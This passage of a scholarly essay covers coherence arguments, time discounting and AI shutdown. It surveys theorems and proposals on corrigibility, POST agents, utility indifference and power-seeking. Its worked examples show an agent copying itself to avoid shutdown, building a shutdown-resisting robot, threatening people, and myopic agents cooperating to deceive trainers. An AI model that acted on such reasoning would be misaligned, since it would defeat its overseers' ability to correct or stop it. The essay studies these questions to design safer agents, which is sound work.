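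A single agent with fixed weights might also press the button ten times. Suppose it multiplies value by 0.05 for each episode of delay. A press is then worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to it, and in the first episode it already approves of all its later presses. The total of −80 would not show that this agent was incoherent, because it doesn't value all ten rewards equally. Demski notes that an agent must behave as though it had fixed weights if it takes every change that is better for one of its decisions and worse for none. An agent that cares only about the present episode makes the same choices at the button as one whose fixed weights fall very steeply. The two differ when nothing is at stake in the present episode, because the episode-only agent then has no reason to refuse to sign away its next reward for nothing.

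The hyperbolic discounter can't use the same defence. Its day-0 self and day-10 self would both rather have the $100 they would have had without any trades, so their loss is waste whether we count them as one agent or two. The trader profits because the two selves fail to coordinate, as business partners might.

Strotz thought of a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared the person to a family of brothers who live off an estate. The eldest decides how to divide each year's income, but everyone knows that he will die within the year and the next brother will take over. Each brother may sensibly undo the previous brother's arrangements, so it is unclear what the family as a whole wants. Callender makes a related point about taste. He used to prefer chocolate ice cream to coffee and now prefers coffee, and few people would call the change irrational.

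One difficulty with this view is that it would also excuse the pizza eater, who makes his trades one after another. If each moment's self is a separate agent, nobody has ever been inconsistent, and money pumps can't reveal a fault in anyone. Making a decision takes time, so a self that lasted only an instant could hardly decide anything. And the hyperbolic discounter's change of mind differs from Callender's, because it follows from preferences the agent already has on day 0, and the agent can work out in advance exactly when it will happen.

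Philosophers also disagree about whether being open to exploitation shows that someone is irrational. Callender imagines a discounter who takes off 5 per cent at every step except one, where the rate is 4.99 per cent. In principle a trader could exploit the difference, but if she has good reason to think that no such trader exists, it is hard to see what she has done wrong. An old objection to money pumps is that someone can avoid exploitation without curing the underlying irrationality. Levy (2014) argues in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic* that this objection also applies to newer versions of the pump that were meant to escape it.

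Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, considers resolute people, who carry out their earlier plans. Nobody can exploit them, but he argues that rationality applies to each action separately and so doesn't require resoluteness. If he is right, the hyperbolic discounter may be rational every day and still lose money. Its rationality would matter to someone deciding whether to blame it, but it would lose just as much, and resource coherence is about the losses.

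Some natural ways of caring about one's later selves produce inconsistency. A person might say she cares less about her distant future because less of her present self will be around to enjoy it. Ahmed (2018) argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that the standard version of this reasoning can justify only a form of discounting that others can exploit.

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, assume more concern for later selves and reach a similar result. They argue that a forward-looking person should care about her overall well-being in every future period, including how she will then feel about what lies ahead, and that this makes her time-inconsistent. Suppose that today, on day 0, she gives her overall well-being on day 1 a weight of 0.4, on day 2 a weight of 0.4², and so on. The pleasures of day 2 then count twice, once directly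 and once because her day-1 self looks forward to them. Her total weights on the pleasures of days 0 to 3 are 1, 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256. The drop from day 0 to day 1 is much steeper than any later one, so when day 1 comes, she will give it more weight relative to day 2 than she had planned.

### Deals between successive selves

If the ten agents at the button could make a deal, most of them would gain. Xu and Hubinger imagine that each agrees not to press if its predecessor doesn't. An agent that would otherwise have got −9 then gets 0, so even an agent that cares only about its own episode has a reason to agree. The agents may not need to communicate, because if each knows that the others reason exactly as it does, its own decision not to press is evidence that its predecessor didn't press. Philosophers call this reasoning superrationality.

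Such deals break down easily. An agent that considers only what its action will cause has no reason to take part, because its predecessor has already acted. The first agent has no predecessor and gains by pressing. If every agent knows its place in the sequence, the second can work out that the first pressed, the third that the second did, and so on, so the deal fails. The result is different if none of them knows its place, each thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being first, and each expects all ten to choose alike. Pressing then has an expected value of 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 and refraining has a value of 0, so they all refrain.

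Uncertainty about time can have this effect without any deal. In another of Xu and Hubinger's examples, the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past step 1,000 does better by not pressing, even though it cares only about its own reward.

These examples worried Xu and Hubinger because they wanted agents that always press the button. They saw deceiving trainers as sacrificing reward now for reward later, and had hoped that a myopic AI would have no reason to do this. They suggested that designers may also need to give the AI a way of making decisions that rejects such deals, and to make sure the AI never replaces that way of making decisions. Myopia also doesn't determine what an agent wants within an episode, since its goal could simply be not to press the button. Xu and Hubinger thought this problem was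 unlikely to matter much in practice.

Demski points out that even an exponential discounter can disagree with its later self if others can predict its choices. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. An agent that considers only what its choice will cause would bind itself before the prediction to take only the closed box, but takes both boxes once the predictor has acted. Fixed weights on dates therefore prevent reversals that come from discounting, but not all reversals.

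### The pull towards consistency

Demski expects many systems to make themselves more consistent if they can. The hyperbolic discounter has an obvious reason to, because on day 0 it wants its day-10 self to wait for the $130. If it could rewrite its own preferences, it could permanently fix the weight it now gives each calendar date. Day 10 would always have a weight of 1/11 and day 12 a weight of 1/13, so on day 10 it would still prefer to wait for the $130, and the trader could no longer profit.

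This change would also make the agent more patient. The agent would otherwise always value tomorrow's payments at half of today's. After the change, on day 1,000 it would weight that day at 1/1001 and the next at 1/1002, which are almost equal. In this case, removing an inconsistency leads an agent to behave as though it had a longer horizon, and someone who expects coherent agents to be far-sighted can fairly cite the example.

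But the patience comes from the shape of the hyperbolic curve, which is nearly flat at long delays. If the agent with a moving seven-day window locked in its day 0 weights, it would care about nothing after day 7. An exponential discounter has no reason to lock in its weights, because its preferences are already consistent over time. An agent that cares only about the present episode has no reason to change its successors' preferences, unless doing so brings it some reward before the episode ends.

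Outside influences can also make an agent's planning more consistent. Strotz supposed that most people are born discounting the near future steeply and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently. Competition between firms may favour patient ones, and training may lengthen or shorten an AI system's horizon, but both are empirical questions. An agent that rewrites itself gives up some ability to respond to what it learns, and Strotz gave this as the reason people are reluctant to bind themselves.

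### How far ahead a consistent agent looks

Coherence over time requires an agent to keep the same relative weights on the same dated outcomes unless it learns something new, but it doesn't determine how large those weights are. Callender derives exponential discounting from two principles: an agent shouldn't care whether an event is past, present or future, and it shouldn't care about the event's calendar date in itself. He points out that this argument doesn't determine the discount rate. An agent that satisfies both principles can discount very steeply, not discount at all, or even give later outcomes more weight than earlier ones.

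Many philosophers and economists have held that people shouldn't discount at all. Frank Ramsey, for example, called discounting "ethically indefensible". To support that conclusion, Callender suggests a stricter principle, under which the delay between two outcomes doesn't matter either. Someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would then have to prefer a red car in a hundred years to a blue car today. Callender suspects that defending any such principle means giving up the view, common among economists since David Hume, that we can criticise a set of preferences for being inconsistent but can't criticise a single preference for its content. Coherence arguments criticise only inconsistency, so someone who wants to prove that an agent will care about the distant future also needs a premise about what is worth caring about, or about how the agent came to have its goals.

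*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) shows that, for plans over an endless future, a few simple conditions, including stationarity, imply some impatience, or preference for earlier satisfaction, at least for certain broad classes of plans. These conditions go beyond avoiding waste, so the result doesn't prove that every coherent agent is impatient, but it makes it harder to claim that consistency favours caring equally about all future times.

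Callender has also defended non-exponential discounting, partly by challenging the principle that preferences shouldn't rest on arbitrary differences. Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness arguments against temporal discounting*, gives reasons to resist that challenge. They disagree about which patterns of discounting are rational, but a very steep exponential discounter would meet even the stricter of their two standards.

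The discount factor affects whether an agent expands. Suppose the farmer's pump turns 10 litres of water into 15, and he values small amounts of water in proportion to their size. If his daily discount factor is 0.5 and the water arrives tomorrow, the 15 litres are worth only 7.5 to him today, so he doesn't prime the pump. If his factor is 0.99, he would prime it even if he had to wait 40 days. But if the water arrives within the hour, he should prime the pump with either factor. Similarly, an agent that cares only about the present episode has reason to acquire more resources if it can get and use them before the episode ends.

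## Constructed agents that accept shutdown and correction

If switching off the heating controller would let its room go cold tonight, disabling the off switch would serve the controller's goal, just as locking the window would. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot has the same form and also covers being given a new goal.

### When resistance pays

Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a short life, worth 2 by the standards of its goal, or a long one, worth 10, depending on whether its makers switch it off early. If it does nothing, its expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. It could instead give up 1, perhaps by using computing time to copy itself elsewhere, and raise its chance of a long life to 0.9. Its expected value would then be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, so it should do this. It would give up anything up to 3.2, because the extra 0.4 chance of gaining 8 is worth 0.4 × 8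 = 3.2.

This reasoning needs several premises besides the absence of waste. The most important is that the agent's goal ranks futures in which it keeps running above futures in which it stops. The agent must also have some way to change the odds of being stopped that gains it more than it gives up. It must not count interfering as a loss in itself, and it must not learn anything from its makers' wish to stop it that makes continuing to run look worse. A short time horizon can also break the argument. If the extra 8 arrives ten days later and the agent halves value for each day of delay, the 8 is worth less than 0.01 today, and the agent should keep its 1.

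In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) turned the argument into theorems. His agent can prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. He assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it reasons backwards from its later choices, and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. If the agent prefers the outcome it expects with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent people from pressing it. If it prefers the outcome it expects with the button pressed, it will press the button. He also proves that more patient agents will give up more to control the button.

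Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog would rather eat something foul it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes might behave the same way. A request also gives the agent information. Suppose it convinces our agent that continuing to run has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that the agent values at −50. The long life is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, and the agent would rather stop.

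But if the agent thinks its makers are probably mistaken and puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, the long life is still worth 7 and it resists. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes the same weakness in designs that rely on an agent learning from human requests. The information also makes no difference if the agent doesn't mind the disaster. Thorstad replies that it takes a separate argument to show that an AI system would be so indifferent to people that it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe, since a system may fall well short of doing everything we want without being that bad. He is right that the theorem doesn't show that AI systems would be this indifferent, but Thornley wants a design that would work even if they were.

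### No preference between long lives and short ones

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the premise that the agent ranks lives of different lengths. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the agent's life, its sequence of situations and actions until shutdown. A POST agent that makes paperclips may prefer 2 paperclips to 1 in a short life, and 10 to 9 in a long one, but it has no preference between a short life with 2 and a long one with 10, or even 10,000. This is a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, except that no improvement to either option, however large, creates a preference.

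Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent that lacks a preference between two options chooses between them at random. Thornley argues that this does not mean a POST agent would choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it, because a competent agent never thinks any length of life impossible. Its real choices are therefore between gambles over the same set of lengths, such as one with a 99 per cent chance of a short life and one with a 99 per cent chance of a long life.

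To deal with such gambles, he adds a condition that he illustrates with an ice cream shop where a spinning wheel picks the customer's flavour. A customer with no preference between any two flavours won't slip the server a dollar to bias the wheel. In the same way, an agent with no preference between short lives and long ones won't give anything up to make one more likely. If two gambles cover the same lengths, and one is better at some length and at least as good at every other, the agent takes that one. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.

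Our agent could give up 1 unit for a better chance of a long life. It would then have 1 instead of 2 in a short life, and 9 instead of 10 in a long one. It declines because it would be worse off at both lengths, although an ordinary agent would count the same trade as a gain of 2.2.

Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one option is better at one length and worse at another. Thornley therefore adds that the agent maximises expected utility among lives of any one length, that its preferences are transitive, that they satisfy a weak form of independence, and that designers have fixed an exchange rate between gains at different lengths. He proves that such an agent picks the option with the highest value of

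u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …,

where each u is the option's expected utility if the agent's life turns out to have a particular length. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each u by the probability of that length under the option. In our example, refusing to pay scores 2 + 10 = 12 and paying scores 1 + 9 = 10.

The agent thus maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment, and who would still make long-term investments. Suppose the agent can earn $1 for its user now or $3 in the second period of a long life. Summed over a short life and a long one, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. Designers can weight the lengths so that the agent acts as though short lives were rare, but nothing the agent does will change those weights.

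The POST agent is a counterexample to the claim that a resource-coherent agent must resist shutdown. It never picks an option when another is better at one trajectory length and as good at the rest, because the other option has a higher sum, so it wastes nothing that it cares about. It is not a counterexample to the claim about acquiring resources, because a POST agent that wants paperclips will still want more steel, which means more paperclips however long it runs.

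### Resistance that costs nothing, and other gaps

Thornley's proof that neutral agents allow shutdown applies when resisting makes the agent worse off for at least one trajectory length and better off for none. He thinks this is almost always true, since resisting takes time and energy that the agent could spend on its goal. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because the site is convenient. He suggests installing several independent switches, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance.

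A subtler exception arises when the agent treats its own survival as evidence. Suppose it reasons that if it resists and is still running later, it must be more powerful than it had thought, so it expects a long life after resisting to be worth 12 instead of 9. Resisting then scores 1 + 12 = 13, against 12 for doing nothing, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving without resisting would also be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to leave the agent alone. He adds that surviving after a feeble effort would be stronger evidence of power than surviving after a great one, so the agent would prefer feeble efforts, which rarely succeed. These replies make the problem look less serious, but they depend on how a real agent would interpret its own survival.

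Neutrality also makes an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or get $2 by stealing. If it works, it has a 99 per cent chance of continuing to run and earning another $100. If it steals, that chance is 1 per cent. The user can expect about $100 from work and $3 from theft. The neutral agent steals, because stealing yields a dollar more whether it is shut down early or keeps running. Thornley's answer is that the agent won't resist being switched off, so people can retrain it to care about not stealing. This is a good answer if people can survive the damage the agent does before they discover how it behaves.

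Thorstad thinks POST gives up too much. He compares the neutral agent to a man who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will wish he had kept the money. The man forgets that paying makes jail less likely. In Thorstad's example game, an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend play from two steps to five. Agents trained in the usual way often learn to press it and collect more coins. The neutral agent chooses at random between the two lengths, however many coins the longer game offers.

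Thornley had considered a similar comparison. Reasoning like the tax dodger's fails for someone who prefers freedom to jail, but the POST agent doesn't prefer the longer game to the shorter one, so it has made no mistake by its own standards. A user who wanted the coins does lose out, and whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on how likely other agents would be to resist shutdown. Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents to be neutral in games of this kind.

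### Can someone exploit a POST agent?

A POST agent's preferences are incomplete, so a trader might try the same pump that threatened the egg's owner. The trader would offer the agent a short life worth 2 in exchange for its long life worth 10, and then a long life worth 9 in exchange for the short one.

The rule that protected her also makes this agent refuse the last trade, because it has already turned down the long life worth 10. Thornley treats this as a case of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan.

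In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson defends the opposite view, that rational preferences must be complete. In an online exchange about Thornley's rule, he objected that the agent has no reason to refuse the last trade when it gets there. The long life worth 10 is gone, and the short life it holds is no better than the long life on offer. The rule lets a choice depend on options that are no longer available, which he thinks is irrational. He added that wanting to avoid the pump can't by itself justify the rule, because an agent could avoid the pump just as well by completing its preferences.

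Thornley answers in the POST paper that it matters little whether resolute choice is irrational in this sense, because a designer only needs agents to be able to choose resolutely, and they clearly can. This is enough to answer the objection about waste, since an agent that follows the rule doesn't lose anything. Gustafsson's second point bears instead on whether an agent able to rewrite itself would keep its gaps. The pump gives such an agent equal reason to adopt either remedy, so the outcome would depend on what training had already given it and on which change was easier to make.

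Neutral agents also violate independence, and resoluteness is less reassuring here. Thornley adapts an example from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and three colleagues. An agent is certain to earn $2 in its first two days, and then a coin is tossed. After tails, it will run for a third day and earn nothing that day. After heads, it has a 20 per cent chance of reaching the third day, when it would earn $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown after heads, raising that chance to 80 per cent.

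The robot doesn't change the value of a short life, but it makes a long life more likely to have followed heads, which raises average earnings on the third day of a long life from $0.50 to about $1.33. The neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is free, and would pay up to about 41 cents for it if it weights both lengths equally. After the coin lands heads, however, the robot affects only the odds of a long life, which the agent ignores, so the agent would sell it for a penny. A trader could sell the agent the robot for 40 cents before the toss and buy it back for a penny after it lands heads.

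An agent that foresees the resale won't buy, while one that sticks to its plan won't sell and so ends up with a robot that resists shutdown. Thornley concedes this downside but expects it to matter little, because such commitments use up resources and people could easily notice the ways of making them that use the fewest. An agent that could bind itself freely would also do best, or nearly so, by arranging to shut down at once after any news except the very best, and so would rarely resist.

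### Paying an agent to stop

An older approach keeps preferences complete but changes how much the agent values shutdown. Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues examined versions of it in their paper. In our example, designers could add a bonus of 8 to the short life, so that both lives are worth 10. Doing nothing is then worth 10 and giving up 1 to avoid shutdown is worth 9, so the agent does nothing.

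The bonus must match what the agent would get if it avoided shutdown altogether. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a bonus equal to what the agent would expect to get once it has reached the point where someone can press the button. An agent given this bonus may still avoid that point if it expects to do better by never reaching it.

Even with a correct bonus, an agent may not preserve its makers' ability to stop it as it changes and builds other agents. An agent that expects 10 either way loses nothing if its button breaks, or if it builds a helper that has no button. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would preserve this ability, but Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reports that they proved the designs they considered don't achieve this and concluded that the problem was still wide open.

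Indifferent agents also plan as though they will certainly not be shut down. For example, an agent that can earn its user $10 today or $100 next year will wait even with a 99 per cent chance of shutdown before then, because the bonus it gets if shut down would replace the lost $100. Waiting is worth only $1 to the user on average. Thornley counts this against the method, since designers can adjust how much weight a POST agent gives to each trajectory length.

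Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, propose a repair called causal indifference. The agent adds together how well it would do if people were made to let it run and how well it would obey if they were made to tell it to stop. The second part counts no matter how unlikely an order to stop is, so the agent has a reason to stay able to obey and to avoid building helpers that can't. Their proof assumes that an indifferent agent will leave people vigilant enough to give the order when they need to. But an agent indifferent to whether they give the order may have no reason to warn them that they should.

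### Wanting to stop

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system has a reason to do a job if people will switch it off once the job is done. Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers could train this goal through rewards and that it avoids some of the dangers of instrumental convergence. They also think it would provide trip wires for dangerous abilities. For example, a system that learned to get past its safeguards could use that skill to switch itself off, which would alert its developers.

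Soares and colleagues had objected that a system that wants to be shut down would manipulate people into pressing the button. Suppose honest work gives it a 95 per cent chance of shutdown and a frightening threat gives it 99 per cent. If it cares only about being shut down, it will make the threat. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this objection. The exact goal also matters. A system that wants to shut down once is satisfied when it stops, but one that wants to stay off for good has a reason to make sure beforehand that nobody can restart it, and might use a lot of resources to do so.

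### Must an agent keep its goals?

The farmer refused the pill that would make him a thief because he judged the future by the goal he had at the time. Many arguments that AI systems will resist correction assume that agents judge the future this way. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require this. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But they argue that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterward.

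Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and never finishes. In an online debate about the paper, one critic argued that her mistake happens when she decides not to press, because she still wants the wall to be blue at that moment and needs to keep her goal to make it so. Southan holds that even if she uses her current goal to look ahead, she may treat its later failure as irrelevant because she will no longer have the goal.

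The critic seems right about an agent that wants the wall to be blue whether or not it still cares tomorrow. If pressing the button uses no resources and serves that want better, declining is wasteful by the agent's standards on the first day. But Southan and his colleagues have a good case when the goal is of a different kind. One of their characters, Ronya, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. If she wants only to act on her goal for as long as she has it, she can drop it on Monday, refuse cake on Tuesday, and lose nothing on either day.

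Another participant described the difference by how an agent scores the future. It can score each later moment by the goal it has now or by the goal it will have then. An agent of the first kind protects its goals. The problem with the second kind is that it scores highest by rewriting itself to want something very easy. Southan agreed that AI systems would plausibly be of the first kind, since people are roughly like that and current systems seem to be too, but he pointed out that this is a claim about which agents people are likely to build, not about what rationality requires. When someone asked him how to build an agent with the looser kind of goal, he said he hadn't thought about it.

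## Theorems about optimal policies

Agents like the print program and the POST agent are counterexamples to claims about what every resource-coherent agent must do, but testing Omohundro's claim about "almost any goal" requires counting goals. Alex Turner and his colleagues have done this in a mathematical model that fixes the agent's environment and varies its goal.

### Six ways to hand out three rewards

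*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts with a Markov decision process, the model of states, actions and rewards that researchers also use to study spending limits, but leaves the rewards unspecified. A goal assigns a numerical reward to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets the highest attainable value under that goal.

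Suppose an agent stands at a door. It can stop forever, or it can enter a room and stay forever at either the desk or the sofa. These three outcomes give rewards of 10, 5 and 0 per step, in an unspecified order.

| Stopped | Desk | Sofa | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Stop |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Stop |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Enter |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Enter |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Enter |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Enter |

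Stopping is best in two of the six cases, and this holds for any three different rewards. If the room had a thousand places to stay, stopping would be best in 1 case in 1,001.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting. They take any reward function, or any probability distribution D over reward functions, and list all the versions they can make by swapping rewards between states. They write "≥most" between two quantities if, for every starting D, the first quantity is larger in at least as many versions as it is smaller. A tie is enough, so "most" can mean half. The count also weights all versions equally although, as they note, some may be more likely than others to become the goal of a real system.

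### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they first count how often a policy visits each state. The present state counts as 1 visit, the next as γ and the one after that as γ², where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.5, an agent that stops at the door makes 1 visit to the door and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 visit to the stopped state. The policy's value is the sum of each state's total multiplied by its reward.

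Let F(s) be the set of all the visit records available to an agent in state s, and let V*(s, γ) be the highest value it can get from them under a reward function r. Then

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − r(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula leaves out r(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

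Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. A stopped agent then has power 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent in the room that can stay at either the desk or the sofa has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If it could still stay at the desk but had to return there after each step on the sofa, its power would be about 7/12 for γ close to 1.

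The first of the two main theorems is that states with more options have more power. For every γ from 0 to 1,

POWER_D(s, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s′, γ)

if F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), meaning that swapping some states in pairs turns every visit record available from s′ into one available from s.

The other theorem is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Let P_D(s, a, γ) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s, for a reward function drawn from D. Then, again for every γ,

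P_D(s, a, γ) ≥most P_D(s, a′, γ)

if the visit records available after a contain a copy of those available after a′, and if the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking a or a′ in s.

The proofs rely on a swap. If stopping at the door is best for some goal, exchanging the rewards of the stopped state and the desk produces a goal for which entering is best. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so the goals for which stopping is best can't outnumber those for which entering is best.

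### How far ahead the agent looks

These theorems hold for every discount factor, but they require an exact copy of one set of options inside another, which Turner and colleagues say is hard to find in practice. Adding a corridor is enough to remove the exact copy. Suppose the agent must spend one step in a corridor before it reaches the desk or the sofa, and that the rewards for the stopped state, corridor, desk and sofa are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in any of the 24 possible orders. If γ is 0.9, stopping is best in 8 orders, the same third as before. If γ is 0.1, stopping is best in 12, because the agent cares mainly about whether the corridor is better than the stopped state. A sufficiently impatient agent is therefore no more likely to enter than to stop.

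Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown avoids this problem by setting γ to 1, so that only the long-run average reward matters. They prove that optimal policies then tend not to end up in any particular state where the agent could stay, provided it could stay somewhere else instead. For example, a robot tends not to stay forever on any particular floor tile, though it may cross the tile. If shutdown is a state the robot can never leave, it can't pass through it in the same way, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. For the same reason, most ways of assigning rewards in Pac-Man make it best not to run straight into a ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

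The first theorem extends more easily to agents that discount slightly, because power changes smoothly as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues left the same extension for optimal actions to future work. Their argument that agents would resist shutdown thus assumes a long horizon, which coherence does not imply.

### From keeping options to gathering resources

Money, energy and computing power don't appear in either theorem. Turner and colleagues conjecture, "extrapolating from our results", that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This is plausible, since resources usually let an agent do more things, though a resource that adds options isn't always worth getting.

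Suppose a patient agent can already reach two places to stay, and could reach a third by fetching a key. Fetching the key takes a little time, so the agent does it only if the third place is its favourite. That is true in two of the six possible orderings of the three places, so the agent fetches the key for only a third of goals. If the key opened ten new places, the agent would fetch it for ten-twelfths of goals. The share of goals for which getting a resource is optimal therefore depends on how much the resource adds to what the agent can already do.

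Turner and colleagues recognise this gap between power and optimal action. In one of their environments, with random rewards and γ equal to 1, an agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3. Moving to the state with less power is optimal with probability 2/3, since the other move is usually a detour. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks an agent's options.

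The best argument for the conjecture comes from Wentworth, whom Turner quotes in a post on coherence and power-seeking. In a real-time strategy game, units and buildings come and go, and over long periods only the quantities of a few resources determine what a player can bring about. Agents that want to control anything far off will therefore compete for the same few resources. This is an empirical claim, and if it is right, a few resources would make many outcomes reachable.

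### A model with resources in it

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had already modeled resources directly. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each from those its resources there allow. Actions may use up resources, return them or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of separate values for each region's final state, and the agent picks the plan with the highest utility.

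A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns what the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. An example is building solar panels that eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that at least one optimal plan then takes resources from the region. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan does so. This also holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

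These are nearly the same four conditions under which the charity kitchen had to hold its fundraising dinner. The theorems prove that an agent expands when all of the conditions hold, but they don't show how often that happens.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or spent. The agent can spend a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, and can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 elsewhere. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If a region it doesn't care about has four usable bits and the other regions contain four 0s, it spends all four bits and turns the 0s into 1s. If the other regions contain two 0s and no spent bits, it needs only two units of energy. Once it has them, the shadow price of energy is zero, and it has no reason to spend the remaining two bits.

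Caring about a region doesn't always protect it. Suppose its residents like the pattern 0101. An agent that wants 1s there will spend the first 0 and use the energy to flip the other, leaving one spent bit and three 1s. This improves the region by the agent's standards but destroys the pattern its residents like.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful system with no interest in people would be unlikely to leave Earth alone, even if space held far more energy. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the system would take that energy as well unless collecting it used up more than it yielded. They expect the system to trade with people only while trade brings in more than force would. They acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside its environment, so the model only crudely represents the agent being switched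 off. The model also has no chance events, so it leaves out the risk of ruin that made the agent with 100 units refuse to expand.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, just as it is unsurprising that he cares little about coffee beans and grinds some every morning. For agents that do care, he points out that designers could give the region where people live a large weight, and resources would then flow into it. The 0101 example suggests that this is not enough, because a larger weight makes the agent work harder at putting 1s in the region. Designers must also get right what the agent values there.

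### Agents that fall short of optimal

Optimality is a demanding assumption. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, for example, but nobody has the power to win the lottery in any useful sense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition.

The later theorems treat a decision-maker as a rule that takes a setting, such as a reward function or just a number, and gives the probability of each outcome. Suppose that every setting that makes the agent favour outcome A has n rearrangements that make it favour a group of outcomes B, and that no two settings have a rearrangement in common. The rule is then retargetable from A to B, and at least n times as many settings make the agent favour B as A. For the optimal agent at the door, n is 2, which gives the 4-to-2 vote. The original theorems guaranteed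 only that at least as many settings would make the agent favour the larger side as the smaller.

Many rules meet the condition, including one that picks a place at random and one that takes a number from 1 to 6, stops if it is 1 and enters otherwise. A rule that always stops doesn't meet it. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, where the player can go down or choose one of four other moves. An agent that takes the move with the highest reward favours the other four under at least four times as many settings as it favours going down. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods improve, engineers will be able to steer trained systems towards more outcomes by changing the reward, which would make the systems more likely to seek power.

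But Turner and Tadepalli also note that a reward function describes a trained agent's goals only loosely. Turner had argued in 2022 that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce a system that tries to maximise reward. Rewards change the system's internal settings during training, and what it pursues in new circumstances is a separate question. This weakens any argument that forecasts how trained systems will behave directly from a count of reward functions.

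*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses part of this problem by looking at goals that fit the training data equally well. Suppose a system meets a shutdown state and a room it could stay in forever, neither of which came up in training. Its learned goal gives a reward of 12 for shutdown, which it can visit only once, and 1 per step for the room. If γ is 0.9, the room is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the system accepts shutdown. If the two rewards are swapped, the room is worth 120 and shutdown is worth 1, so the system avoids shutdown. Both goals give the same rewards for everything in the training data.

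Krakovna and Kramar prove that such an exchange is possible if the discount factor γ is high enough. If γ were 0, for example, the room's repeated rewards would give it no advantage. To conclude that a real system will probably avoid shutdown, we must also assume that training doesn't favour the first of these goals over the second when both fit the data. Training might well favour one, because learning methods have their own tendencies when the data don't determine the goal.

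### Coherence and counting compared

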